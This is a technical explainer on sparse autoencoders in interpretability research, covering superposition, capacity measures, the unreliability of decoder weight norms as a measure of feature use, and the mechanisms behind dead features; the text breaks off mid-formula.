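# Measuring how much sparse autoencoder features are used: weight norms, activations and dead features

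## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what is meant by capacity?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a long list of features and rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few of them. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as text in Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by how its parts work.

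Once researchers have a list of features, they want to know how much each one is used. They can measure the length of the weight vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, or how often and how strongly the feature activates. These measures can give different results, most clearly for dead features, which have weights like any other feature but do not activate on any input in the sample. How much capacity a dead feature wastes depends on what "capacity" means, and the word has at least two meanings that are easy to confuse.

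### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for a given input. The outputs of a layer's N neurons form its activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in N-dimensional space. A language model produces an activation vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

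Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because many neurons are polysemantic, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the layer's space, which need not line up with any neuron. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present at strength $f_i$, the activation vector is the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$ over all the features present.

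A space of N dimensions can hold at most N directions that are all at right angles to one another. A layer can represent more than N features if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They showed it in toy models, small networks trained to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

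*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with three features in a plane. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows start at a common point, 120° apart. The inner product of the activation vector with a feature's arrow gives a reading of that feature's strength. Any two of the arrows have an inner product of −1/2, so if only the first feature is present, at strength $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The two negative readings are interference. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so the plane can carry three features without error when only one is present at a time.

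If two features are present at strength $t$, each reads as only $t/2$ because their arrows partly cancel. If all three are present equally, the arrows sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features present. Overlap causes little error only when features seldom occur together, which is why superposition depends on sparse features.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. How crowded a layer is depends on the directions of its features, so the responses of individual neurons can be a misleading measure of it.

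### What the autoencoder computes

In a toy model the makers know every direction, because they put the true features in themselves. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and the purpose of an SAE is to estimate them from recorded activation vectors. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a bare version with two steps. For a layer of N neurons and a dictionary of D learned features, the encoder computes

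$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b)$$

from the activation vector $x$. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern to look for, and the bias $b$ sets how strong a match has to be before it counts. The output $z$ holds D numbers, zero or positive. The number $z_i$ is the activation of learned feature $i$ on that input (not to be confused with the activation vector $x$, which belongs to the network). The decoder then builds the reconstruction

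$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\,d_i .$$

The column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that feature $i$ adds when it activates, and its length is the feature's decoder norm. Many versions include another bias. Bricken and colleagues, for example, subtract a learned offset from $x$ before encoding and add it back after decoding.

D is usually much larger than N. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused mostly on one with 4,096. With more columns than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write $x$ as a combination of them, so accurate reconstruction alone does not single out a useful dictionary. Requiring that few features be active on any one input narrows the choice, and there are two common ways to impose this requirement.

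The older method is an L1 penalty. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a charge on the total activation, with $\lambda$ setting the price. A simple case shows what the charge does. Suppose one feature, with a decoder vector of length 1, accounts for all of $x$ at a true strength $a$. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty silences weak matches, as intended, but it also shaves something off the strong ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, count this shrinkage among their reasons for dropping the penalty.

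Gao and colleagues use TopK selection instead of an L1 penalty. The encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, and researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. In tests on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, TopK gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than ReLU with an L1 penalty. Neither method guarantees that every feature is used. With $k$ set to 32, each input has 32 active features, but a feature that never ranks among the top 32 is never active.

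Two further conventions affect what can be learned from a weight norm. Under a plain L1 penalty, doubling a feature's decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the feature's penalty. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder column at length 1, the unit-norm convention. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary and instead multiply each activation in the penalty by its decoder norm. The penalty becomes $\lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, so this rescaling no longer reduces it. Decoder norms cannot be used to measure feature use under the unit-norm convention, because a feature that activates constantly and a dead one both have a norm of exactly 1.

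The other convention concerns whether the encoder and decoder share their weights. With tied weights, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the transpose of $W_{\text{enc}}$, so the same vector detects a feature and writes it back. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tie the weights because they expect the two directions to be nearly the same, and because tying halves the memory and makes clear which vector represents the feature. They also normalize the shared vectors to close the same loophole. Tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream (the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to), but it reduced performance somewhat on data from the MLP layers.

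Bricken and colleagues, working on an MLP layer, keep the encoder and decoder matrices separate. They found three features for different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters, whose decoder vectors were close together. Their encoder vectors were further apart, which helped keep the three features from activating on each other's inputs. Bereska and colleagues tie the encoder and decoder weights, accepting that this may worsen reconstruction in exchange for a simpler picture.

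### Room in the layer and slots in the dictionary

Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that researchers discuss under the name of capacity. One of them describes how features share a layer's dimensions. For a feature with direction $w_i$, it is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2},$$

where the sum runs over all the features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has $C_i = 1$, a whole dimension. Two features on opposite arrows get 1/2 each. For the three arrows at 120° the denominator is $1 + 1/4 + 1/4$, so each feature takes up 2/3 of a dimension, and together they fill the plane's two dimensions exactly. The shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), trained toy models operate close to that ceiling. This limited room is layer capacity. (A cruder weight-based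 figure, the Frobenius measure, adds up all the squared weights and divides by the number of neurons.)

Dictionary capacity is the number of slots an SAE has for learned features. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 33,554,432 slots on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. About 65% of the slots never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues put the number of live features in that dictionary at 12 million. The weights of the other 21 million or so slots still took up memory.

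The dead features took up no capacity in Claude itself, however. Researchers train an SAE on activation vectors recorded from a finished network, so training the SAE does not change the network's outputs. If $z_i$ is zero on every input, so is $z_i d_i$, and deleting the slot changes none of the SAE's reconstructions. A dead feature therefore uses dictionary capacity, since its slot could have held something useful, but no layer capacity. By contrast, if the network gives a direction to a true feature that occurs rarely, that feature takes up a share of the layer even on inputs where it is absent, because the formula for $C_i$ does not depend on how often a feature occurs.

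Mixing the two senses of capacity gives wrong numbers. For example, an SAE might learn all three arrows at 120° but also have a fourth, dead slot whose decoder vector happens to copy the first. Applying the formula to the dictionary's four columns gives the first feature $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1)$, or 0.4 of a dimension. Its real share in the network is still 0.67, because the fourth vector exists only in the SAE.

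An SAE can have idle slots even when there are features it hasn't found. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete, although most of the slots in their largest dictionary were idle.

Bereska and colleagues define what a feature "consumes" by its activation, rather than by geometry or slots. They divide the feature's total activation across inputs by the total for all features, and treat the result as its share of the network's representational budget. From these shares they compute an effective feature count. A dead feature consumes nothing by this measure. But the budget comes from the L1 penalty, which is used to train the SAE and not the network, so treating it as the network's budget is an assumption that needs testing.

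### Why the count matters

People often quote a dictionary's size without subtracting its dead features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of work by Bricken and colleagues, describes a layer of 512 neurons broken down into more than 4,000 features, which is the size of the dictionary. Anthropic has not published the dimensions of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* assumes a width of about 12,000 and calculates 2,833 features per dimension for the largest SAE, while noting that many of those features were dead. Counting only the 12 million live features gives about 1,000 per dimension. Claims about how much superposition a network has rest on such ratios, but the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the experimenter chooses. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 1 to 256 times the width of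 the same 512-neuron layer. Excluding dead features only partly solves this problem, because the number of live features also grows with the dictionary. For example, the single base64 feature in their 512-feature dictionary split into three in the 4,096-feature one.

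## What does a weight norm measure, and when does it overstate use?

Weight norms work well as a measure of use in toy models because their weight matrices have one column for each true feature. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses a list of feature strengths $f$ into $N$ neurons by computing $x = Wf$. It then uses the same weights to compute a reconstruction of the list, $f' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the network's direction for true feature $i$. After training, the column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not.

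One of these models had 20 features and 5 neurons, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was present on every input, the columns for the five most important features had lengths near 1, and the other fifteen had lengths near 0. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a model with 32 features and 8 neurons, where each feature was absent from 95% of inputs. The model represented 22 of the features well, and the columns for the ten least important features shrank to nearly zero.

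### Why a dropped feature's column shrinks

Elhage and colleagues explain the shrinking with a simplified loss for a version of the model that has no ReLU:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2 .$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference between overlapping features.

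Suppose there is only one neuron, and feature A, with importance 1, already has a column of length 1. Feature B has importance 0.5 and a column of length $s$. The part of the loss that involves B is $0.5(1 - s^2)^2 + 1.5s^2$, where 1.5 is the sum of the two importances, because each feature interferes with the other. This loss is 0.5 at $s = 0$, about 0.88 at $s^2 = 0.5$ and 1.5 at $s = 1$. Any length above zero increases the loss, so training shrinks B's column to nearly zero. With a ReLU, some of the interference adds nothing to the loss and more features fit, but which ones fit still depends on reconstruction error and interference.

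The column shrinks because feature B keeps occurring in the data, and each time it does, whatever remains of its column adds an error to the reading of A. A dead feature in an SAE, however, never activates, so its column adds no error and minimizing the loss does not shorten it.

### Counting features with the Frobenius measure

If every represented feature has a column of length 1 and every dropped feature has a column of length 0, adding up the squared lengths counts the represented features. This sum equals the sum of all the squared weights in the matrix, which mathematicians call the squared Frobenius norm. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the Frobenius measure:

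$$\psi_{\text{Frob}} = \frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 .$$

For the model with five columns of length 1 and five neurons, it is one feature per neuron.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the number of dimensions per feature for models with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. As they made the features sparser, this number fell, but it levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2. At 1/2, the features were arranged in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing a dimension.

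Bereska and colleagues inverted the ratio to get a weight-based baseline for their own measure. They note that Elhage and colleagues intended it as a convenient summary for toy models with equally important features, not as a general measure of superposition. The ratio also requires knowing which column belongs to which true feature.

Researchers still use weight norms on toy models. For *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained models with 100 features and 20 neurons, some in the ordinary way and some adversarially, meaning that half the training loss came from inputs altered to make the network fail. The Frobenius measure was lower for the adversarially trained models. Elimadi also used data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and counted a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model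 dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Elimadi could confirm that the column lengths were right in this case because the data came with a list of which features were strong and which were weak.

Even in a toy model, the Frobenius measure counts features correctly only if the columns for represented features have length 1. In Bal's most crowded model, 160 features shared 20 neurons, and each feature was absent from 99% of inputs. The squared column lengths averaged about 1.40. The Frobenius measure is therefore 160 × 1.40 / 20, or 11.2 features per neuron, although the data contained only 8 per neuron.

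According to Elhage and colleagues, the extra length compensates for the slightly negative bias that crowded models use to cut off interference. For example, with a bias of −0.4 and a squared length of 1.4, the network outputs the correct value for a feature of strength 1, since 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) avoids this problem by counting features with the participation ratio of the column norms. If $k$ columns have the same length and the rest are zero, the ratio is $k$, regardless of that length. In a layer of $N$ neurons, a ratio up to $N$ is compatible with no overlap between features. A ratio above $N$ but below the number of true features means that features overlap and that the network has dropped some of the true features.

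### Fractions of a dimension

Neither count shows how the represented features divide up the layer. For that, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. (This $D_i$, with a subscript, has nothing to do with the dictionary size $D$.) The numerator is the extent to which the network represents the feature, and the denominator is roughly how many features share its direction. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity. Their formula is the $C_i$ of the previous section, which results from multiplying the top and bottom of $D_i$ by $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$. For a column of exactly zero the formula is undefined, and they set the capacity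 to 0.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports this measure for new copies of the toy model. With 5 neurons, the network represented 16 or 17 features, and with 20 neurons it represented 41 to 46. In both cases the values of $D_i$ added up to about the number of neurons, so the features used all the available space.

Bal prints the formula with $w_i$ in the denominator instead of the unit vector $\hat{w}_i$. The two versions agree only for columns of length 1. A column of length 2 that is orthogonal to all the others should count as one full dimension, but Bal's version gives 4/16, or a quarter.

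The difference matters for Bal's model with 160 features. Each feature scored about 0.08, below the cutoff of 0.1 for features that the network might not represent at all. Bal then found that the squared lengths averaged 1.40 and concluded that the network did represent the features, with each overlapping slightly with very many others. Under the original formula, the score would be 0.08 multiplied by 1.40, or about 0.11, which is just above the cutoff. Checking the lengths was still sensible, but the scores fell below the cutoff partly because of the formula.

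Scherlis and colleagues also work out how a column's length relates to its capacity. In their toy model, the network has to compute a sum of squared features, with weight $v_i$ on feature $i$. The solution has three cases:

- If $v_i$ is low enough, the column is zero and so is the capacity.
- In a middle range, which exists only if the features are sparse enough, features share dimensions. The squared length of each column is then its capacity times a constant.
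- Above a threshold, the feature has a dimension to itself. Its capacity stays at 1, but its squared length equals $v_i$ and keeps growing with it.

Two features with weights of 4 and 9, both above the threshold, would have columns of length 2 and 3. The Frobenius measure would count them as 13, the sum of their squared lengths, although each feature takes up exactly one dimension.

*Spectral Superposition* derives a similar proportionality for toy models that have filled their capacity. Features fall into groups that share a set of dimensions, and each feature's share is its squared length divided by a constant for the group. For the three arrows at 120° the constant is 1.5, so arrows of length 1 get 2/3 of a dimension each. In these toy models, column length therefore reflects how much of the layer's capacity a feature takes up, but the constant can differ between groups.

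A feature's share of a dimension is also not the same as its usefulness. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) computed $D_i$ for ordinary feed-forward networks. They found that a scaling factor on the network's output could strongly change the distribution of $D_i$ scores, and they conclude that $D_i$ is useful for measuring superposition but is not a conclusive measure of feature quality. They also point out that researchers usually don't know the relevant input features, so researchers can't check the scores against them.

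### Column lengths in a learned dictionary

In an SAE, the columns belong to learned features, and the researcher chooses how many there are. Bereska and colleagues take a column's norm to indicate what a feature could represent, but they do not treat it as a measure of use because of dead features. They also found that the Frobenius measure failed when they computed it from SAE weights instead of toy-model weights. How the norm fails as a measure of use depends on the rules the SAE's makers set for the columns.

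Under the unit-norm convention, every squared length is 1, so the Frobenius measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{D} 1 = \frac{D}{N}.$$

For a dictionary of 4,096 unit-norm features on a layer of 512 neurons, the weight-norm measure is 4,096/512 = 8, both before training and if every feature dies. The participation ratio also fails to detect dead features, since it equals $D$ whenever all the columns have the same length. Gao and colleagues had 7% dead features in their largest SAE and up to 90% in tests without measures to prevent them. Two unit-norm dictionaries of the same size with those death rates would get identical scores.

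*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts dead features by activity because its SAEs return every decoder column to length 1 after each training step. It treats a feature as dead if the SAE did not select it on any of the last 10 million activation vectors. No run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints.

Researchers fix the lengths of the decoder columns so that a feature's scale appears only in its activations. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, explains that training would otherwise spread the scale across the encoder weights, the decoder columns and the activations.

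The problem with free norms is that rescaling can change a column's length without changing what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The previous section mentioned this rescaling, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes it. Suppose a feature has the column (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, and an activation of 2, so it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. Doubling the column to (1.2, 1.6) and halving the feature's encoder weights and bias reduces the activation to 1, and the feature still adds (1.2, 1.6).

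More generally, for any positive number $c$,

$$z_i\,d_i = \left(\frac{z_i}{c}\right)(c\,d_i).$$

Multiplying a feature's decoder column by $c > 0$ and dividing its activations by $c$ changes its squared norm by a factor of $c^2$, but the feature still activates on the same inputs and makes the same contribution to each. Doubling every column in the dictionary of 4,096 features and halving the activations would raise the Frobenius measure from 8 to 32 features per neuron without changing any reconstruction.

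*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses this equivalence to normalize the decoder columns after training, rescaling the encoder weights and biases so that the SAE's output stays the same. TopK SAEs need more care because they choose features by comparing scores. Halving one feature's score could push it out of the top $k$, though halving every score would not change the ranking.

With untied weights and a plain L1 penalty, training can keep lowering the penalty by lengthening the decoder columns without limit. Under the norm-weighted penalty of Templeton and colleagues, longer columns no longer lower the penalty. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also uses this penalty in SAEs for models that control robots.

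The loss is then the same for every choice of length, and where a column ends up depends partly on its starting length and on the details of the optimizer. The product $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ does have a definite meaning, as the size of the feature's contribution on a given input, but calculating it requires the activation. (Comparing norms is safer when a single activation drives one column in each of two models, since rescaling affects both columns alike.)

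### Why frequency drops out of the norm

Tied weights remove the freedom to rescale, because lengthening the decoder column also lengthens the encoder vector, which increases the activation instead of reducing it. Each column then has a definite best length, but in the simplest case that length does not depend on how often the feature occurs. The following derivation is original to this report and uses the tied weights and L1 penalty of Bereska and colleagues, without the bias.

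Suppose one isolated true feature has direction $u$, a unit vector. The feature is present with probability $p$ at strength $a$, which makes the activation vector $x = au$. Otherwise, $x = 0$. Suppose also that the SAE's column for this feature is $d = su$, where $s$ is the column's length.

1. When the feature is present, the encoder multiplies $x$ by the same vector $su$, so the activation is $z = sa$.
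2. The decoder adds $z\,d = s^2 a\,u$. The squared error is $(a - s^2 a)^2$, or $a^2(1 - s^2)^2$.
3. The L1 penalty is $\lambda z$, or $\lambda s a$.
4. When the feature is absent, the activation, the error and the penalty are all zero.

The expected loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = p\left[a^2(1 - s^2)^2 + \lambda s a\right].$$

The probability $p$ multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the size of the loss but not the $s$ that minimizes it. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s(1 - s^2) = \lambda/4a$, which does not contain $p$.

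For $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best length is about 0.99 whether a feature occurs on one token in ten or one in ten thousand, although the more frequent feature has a thousand times as much total activation.

The norm is also a poor guide to how strong a feature is. For a feature of strength $a$, a column of length $s > 0$ lowers the loss only if $\lambda/a$ is less than $2s - s^3$. The largest value of $2s - s^3$ is about 1.09, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the best length is zero for any strength below about 0.09. Just above that strength, the best length jumps to about 0.82, then rises slowly towards 1 as the strength increases.

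| Strength $a$ | Best column length $s$, for $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 |

Increasing strength twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2, lengthens the column by less than a fifth, so the norm mainly indicates whether a feature is worth representing under the penalty.

The derivation assumes that no other feature overlaps with this one. When features do overlap, the norm also depends on how often the feature occurs. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with five features in two dimensions. When each feature is present on 5% of inputs, the five normally form a pentagon. As one feature was made rarer, the other four moved towards it, leaving it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, those four formed two opposite pairs, and the rare feature's column fell to zero. In a crowded layer, a feature's column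 helps only when that feature occurs, but it can interfere with the others whenever they occur. If the feature is rare enough, the interference outweighs the benefit.

Frequency can also affect the weights when training stops too early. Bal trained models with 20 features and 20 neurons, where every feature can have its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their columns take longer to settle. In both cases frequency affects the weights, but a researcher could not infer how often a feature occurs from its column's length.

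### Dead columns and nearly empty ones

Dead features cause the largest errors, because their decoder columns get no gradient from the reconstruction loss. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that their encoder weights get no gradient either. A dead feature's decoder column keeps roughly the length it had when the feature died, unless training includes weight decay or an extra term aimed at dead features. In the robot SAEs, for example, decoder columns start at length 0.1, so the column of a feature that never activated would stay near 0.1, while the column of one that died late in training would keep the length it had reached.

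Dead columns also distort the scores of live features, and not only when they copy one (as in the earlier example with the three arrows). Suppose a layer has two neurons and an SAE has two live features, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are at right angles, so each feature has a dimension to itself. Now add a dead feature with column (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Its dot products with the live columns are 0.6 and 0.8, so the denominator of $D_i$ becomes 1 + 0.36 for the first live feature, 1 + 0.64 for the second and 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 for the dead one.

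| Column | Status | $D_i$ without the dead column | $D_i$ with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | live | 1 | 0.74 |
| (0, 1) | live | 1 | 0.61 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | dead | – | 0.50 |

The dead feature appears to take up half a dimension, and the live features appear to overlap with something. The Frobenius measure rises from 1 to 1.5 features per neuron, although nothing in the network has changed.

Scherlis and colleagues interpret $C_i$ as the squared correlation between a feature's strength and the network's linear reading of it, provided that the features vary independently and by equal amounts. A dead feature breaks this condition, which helps explain the mistake. The reading for the first live feature is $z_1 + 0.6z_3$, where $z_3$ is the activation of the dead one. The formula gives 0.74 because it assumes that $z_3$ varies as much as $z_1$. But $z_3$ is always zero, so the reading is just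 $z_1$ and the squared correlation is 1. Deleting the dead columns first would solve the problem, but researchers need activations to identify them.

A column with almost no length can also get a high score, which is the opposite error. Bal's example has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001). Bal's printed formula gives the third column a score of $D_i = 1$, a whole dimension. Restoring the unit vector to the formula makes the score practically zero, because the column's direction overlaps with both of the others.

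But the original formula can also overstate use when a tiny column is at right angles to all the others. For example, with three neurons and the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001), the third column's numerator and denominator are both 0.000001, so it scores 1. Bal's remedy is to check $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ alongside $D_i$. This works in a toy model because the feature strengths have a fixed range, so a column of length 0.001 can hardly affect anything.

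Decoder column norms can misrepresent use in an SAE that doesn't constrain them. A learned feature with a column of length 0.001 and an activation of 1,000 contributes as much to the reconstruction as one with a column of length 1 and an activation of 1. The first feature's small norm makes it look unused, while a dead feature with a column of length 1 looks fully used.

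## Why do some features never activate?

Because of the SAE's equations, the reconstruction loss cannot correct a dead feature, however useful the feature could become. How a feature becomes dead depends on the network's activation vectors and on how researchers train the SAE.

### Why a silent feature gets no gradient

Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a bias $b_i$. Before applying the ReLU, the encoder computes the feature's pre-activation,

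$$h_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i ,$$

and the activation is $z_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i)$. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Let $r = x - x'$ be the part of the activation vector that the reconstruction missed. The gradients of the squared error on one input are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot r)\,\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]\;x ,$$

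where $\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]$ is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. (In a TopK SAE, it is 1 only if the feature is among the $k$ selected.) If the feature is silent, $z_i$ is zero and so is the indicator, and both gradients vanish.

The gradients vanish even when the feature could remove the whole error. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the live features reconstruct it as (3, 0), so the error is $r = (0, 1)$. A silent feature has encoder and decoder vectors of (0, 1) and a bias of −1.5, so its pre-activation is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. An activation of 1 would make the reconstruction perfect, but a slight change to the encoder vector or the bias leaves the pre-activation below zero, so the error doesn't change. An L1 penalty doesn't help, since it also depends on the weights only through the activation $z_i$. Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't help either, because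 the gradient of the shared vector is the sum of the encoder and decoder gradients, which are both zero.

The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its inputs, so a rare feature can still learn from the few inputs that activate it. A dead feature gets no gradient because no input activates it. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, describes the same problem for ReLU units in any network.

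A dead feature gets no gradient through its own activation, but it can come back if something else changes. In SAEs that subtract a learned offset from $x$, gradients through live features keep updating that offset, which shifts the pre-activations of dead features. In a TopK SAE, the scores of other features can fall enough for a dead feature to enter the top $k$.

### What can still move its weights

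Weight decay multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. If it applies to both the encoder vector and the bias, it multiplies the pre-activation by the same number, so a negative pre-activation shrinks towards zero without becoming positive. If it applies only to the encoder vector, the pre-activation moves towards $b_i$, which can make the feature activate only if $b_i$ is positive. Resetting decoder columns to length 1 after each step doesn't change a dead feature's column if its length is already 1.

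The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also move a silent feature. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square. With common settings, each step computes

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

and changes the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. When a feature falls silent, $g$ becomes zero but $m$ keeps 90% of its value at each step, so the weights continue to move. Since $\sqrt{v}$ hardly changes over a few dozen steps, all the remaining movement adds up to about nine times the last update. It follows old gradients and has no connection with the current error, so it could wake the feature only by luck.

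*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) measured this drift in image classifiers with a TopK layer. Adam moved silent neurons the most, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum moved them less. Plain SGD and RMSProp, which keeps $v$ but not $m$, did not move them. Even under Adam, the updates to silent neurons were 5 to 10 times smaller than the average update to live ones.

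### Two routes to death

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate two ways in which a feature can be dead:

- A feature is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input. This can happen in any SAE that uses a ReLU or a similar threshold.
- A feature is dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest.

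Suppose an SAE has four features and $k = 2$. On one input their pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and −2, and on another they are 6, 3, 2 and −1. If all other inputs give the same pattern, the SAE always selects the first two features. The third feature is dead because TopK never selects it, even though its pre-activation is positive. The fourth has a negative pre-activation, so ReLU would set it to zero even if TopK selected it.

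In practice, the fourth feature would never rank among the top $k$ either. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$, and that adding a ReLU to their TopK SAEs made no visible difference to training. A count of the features that never rank therefore includes features that a ReLU would always set to zero.

### A constant part and a varying part

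Simon and colleagues found that many features are dead before training begins. This happens because a few neurons in some layers have large values that barely change from one input to the next, which makes the average activation vector $\mu$ long compared with the variation around it.

At the start of training, the biases are usually zero and the encoder vectors point in random directions. The pre-activation then splits into two parts:

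$$h_i = \underbrace{e_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{e_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift depends on how well the encoder vector aligns with the mean and is the same for every input, while the signal depends on what the input contains.

For example, suppose one neuron always has a value of about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of +0.01 on that neuron shifts a feature's pre-activation by +10, so the feature activates on every input, while a weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10, so the feature never activates. Only features with a weight close to zero on that neuron respond to differences between inputs.

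The outlier ratio measures how far the shifts outweigh the signals. If $\sigma$ is the vector of the neurons' standard deviations,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert} .$$

Norton calls the same ratio the offset and pictures the activation vectors as a cloud of points. Each feature has a boundary that separates the inputs that activate it from the rest. If the cloud surrounds zero, a random boundary usually cuts through it. If the cloud is small and far from zero, most boundaries miss it, so most features activate on every input or on none.

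### From the outlier ratio to a death rate

Simon and colleagues express this as a formula. They assume that each $e_i$ is a random vector of length 1. In a layer of $N$ neurons, the shifts of different features then roughly follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{N}$. The signals also roughly follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{N}$.

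A feature with a negative shift escapes death by ReLU if its signal exceeds the size of the shift on at least one input. More inputs give it more chances. Among $M$ normally distributed signals, the level that one signal exceeds on average is $C$ standard deviations, with

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right),$$

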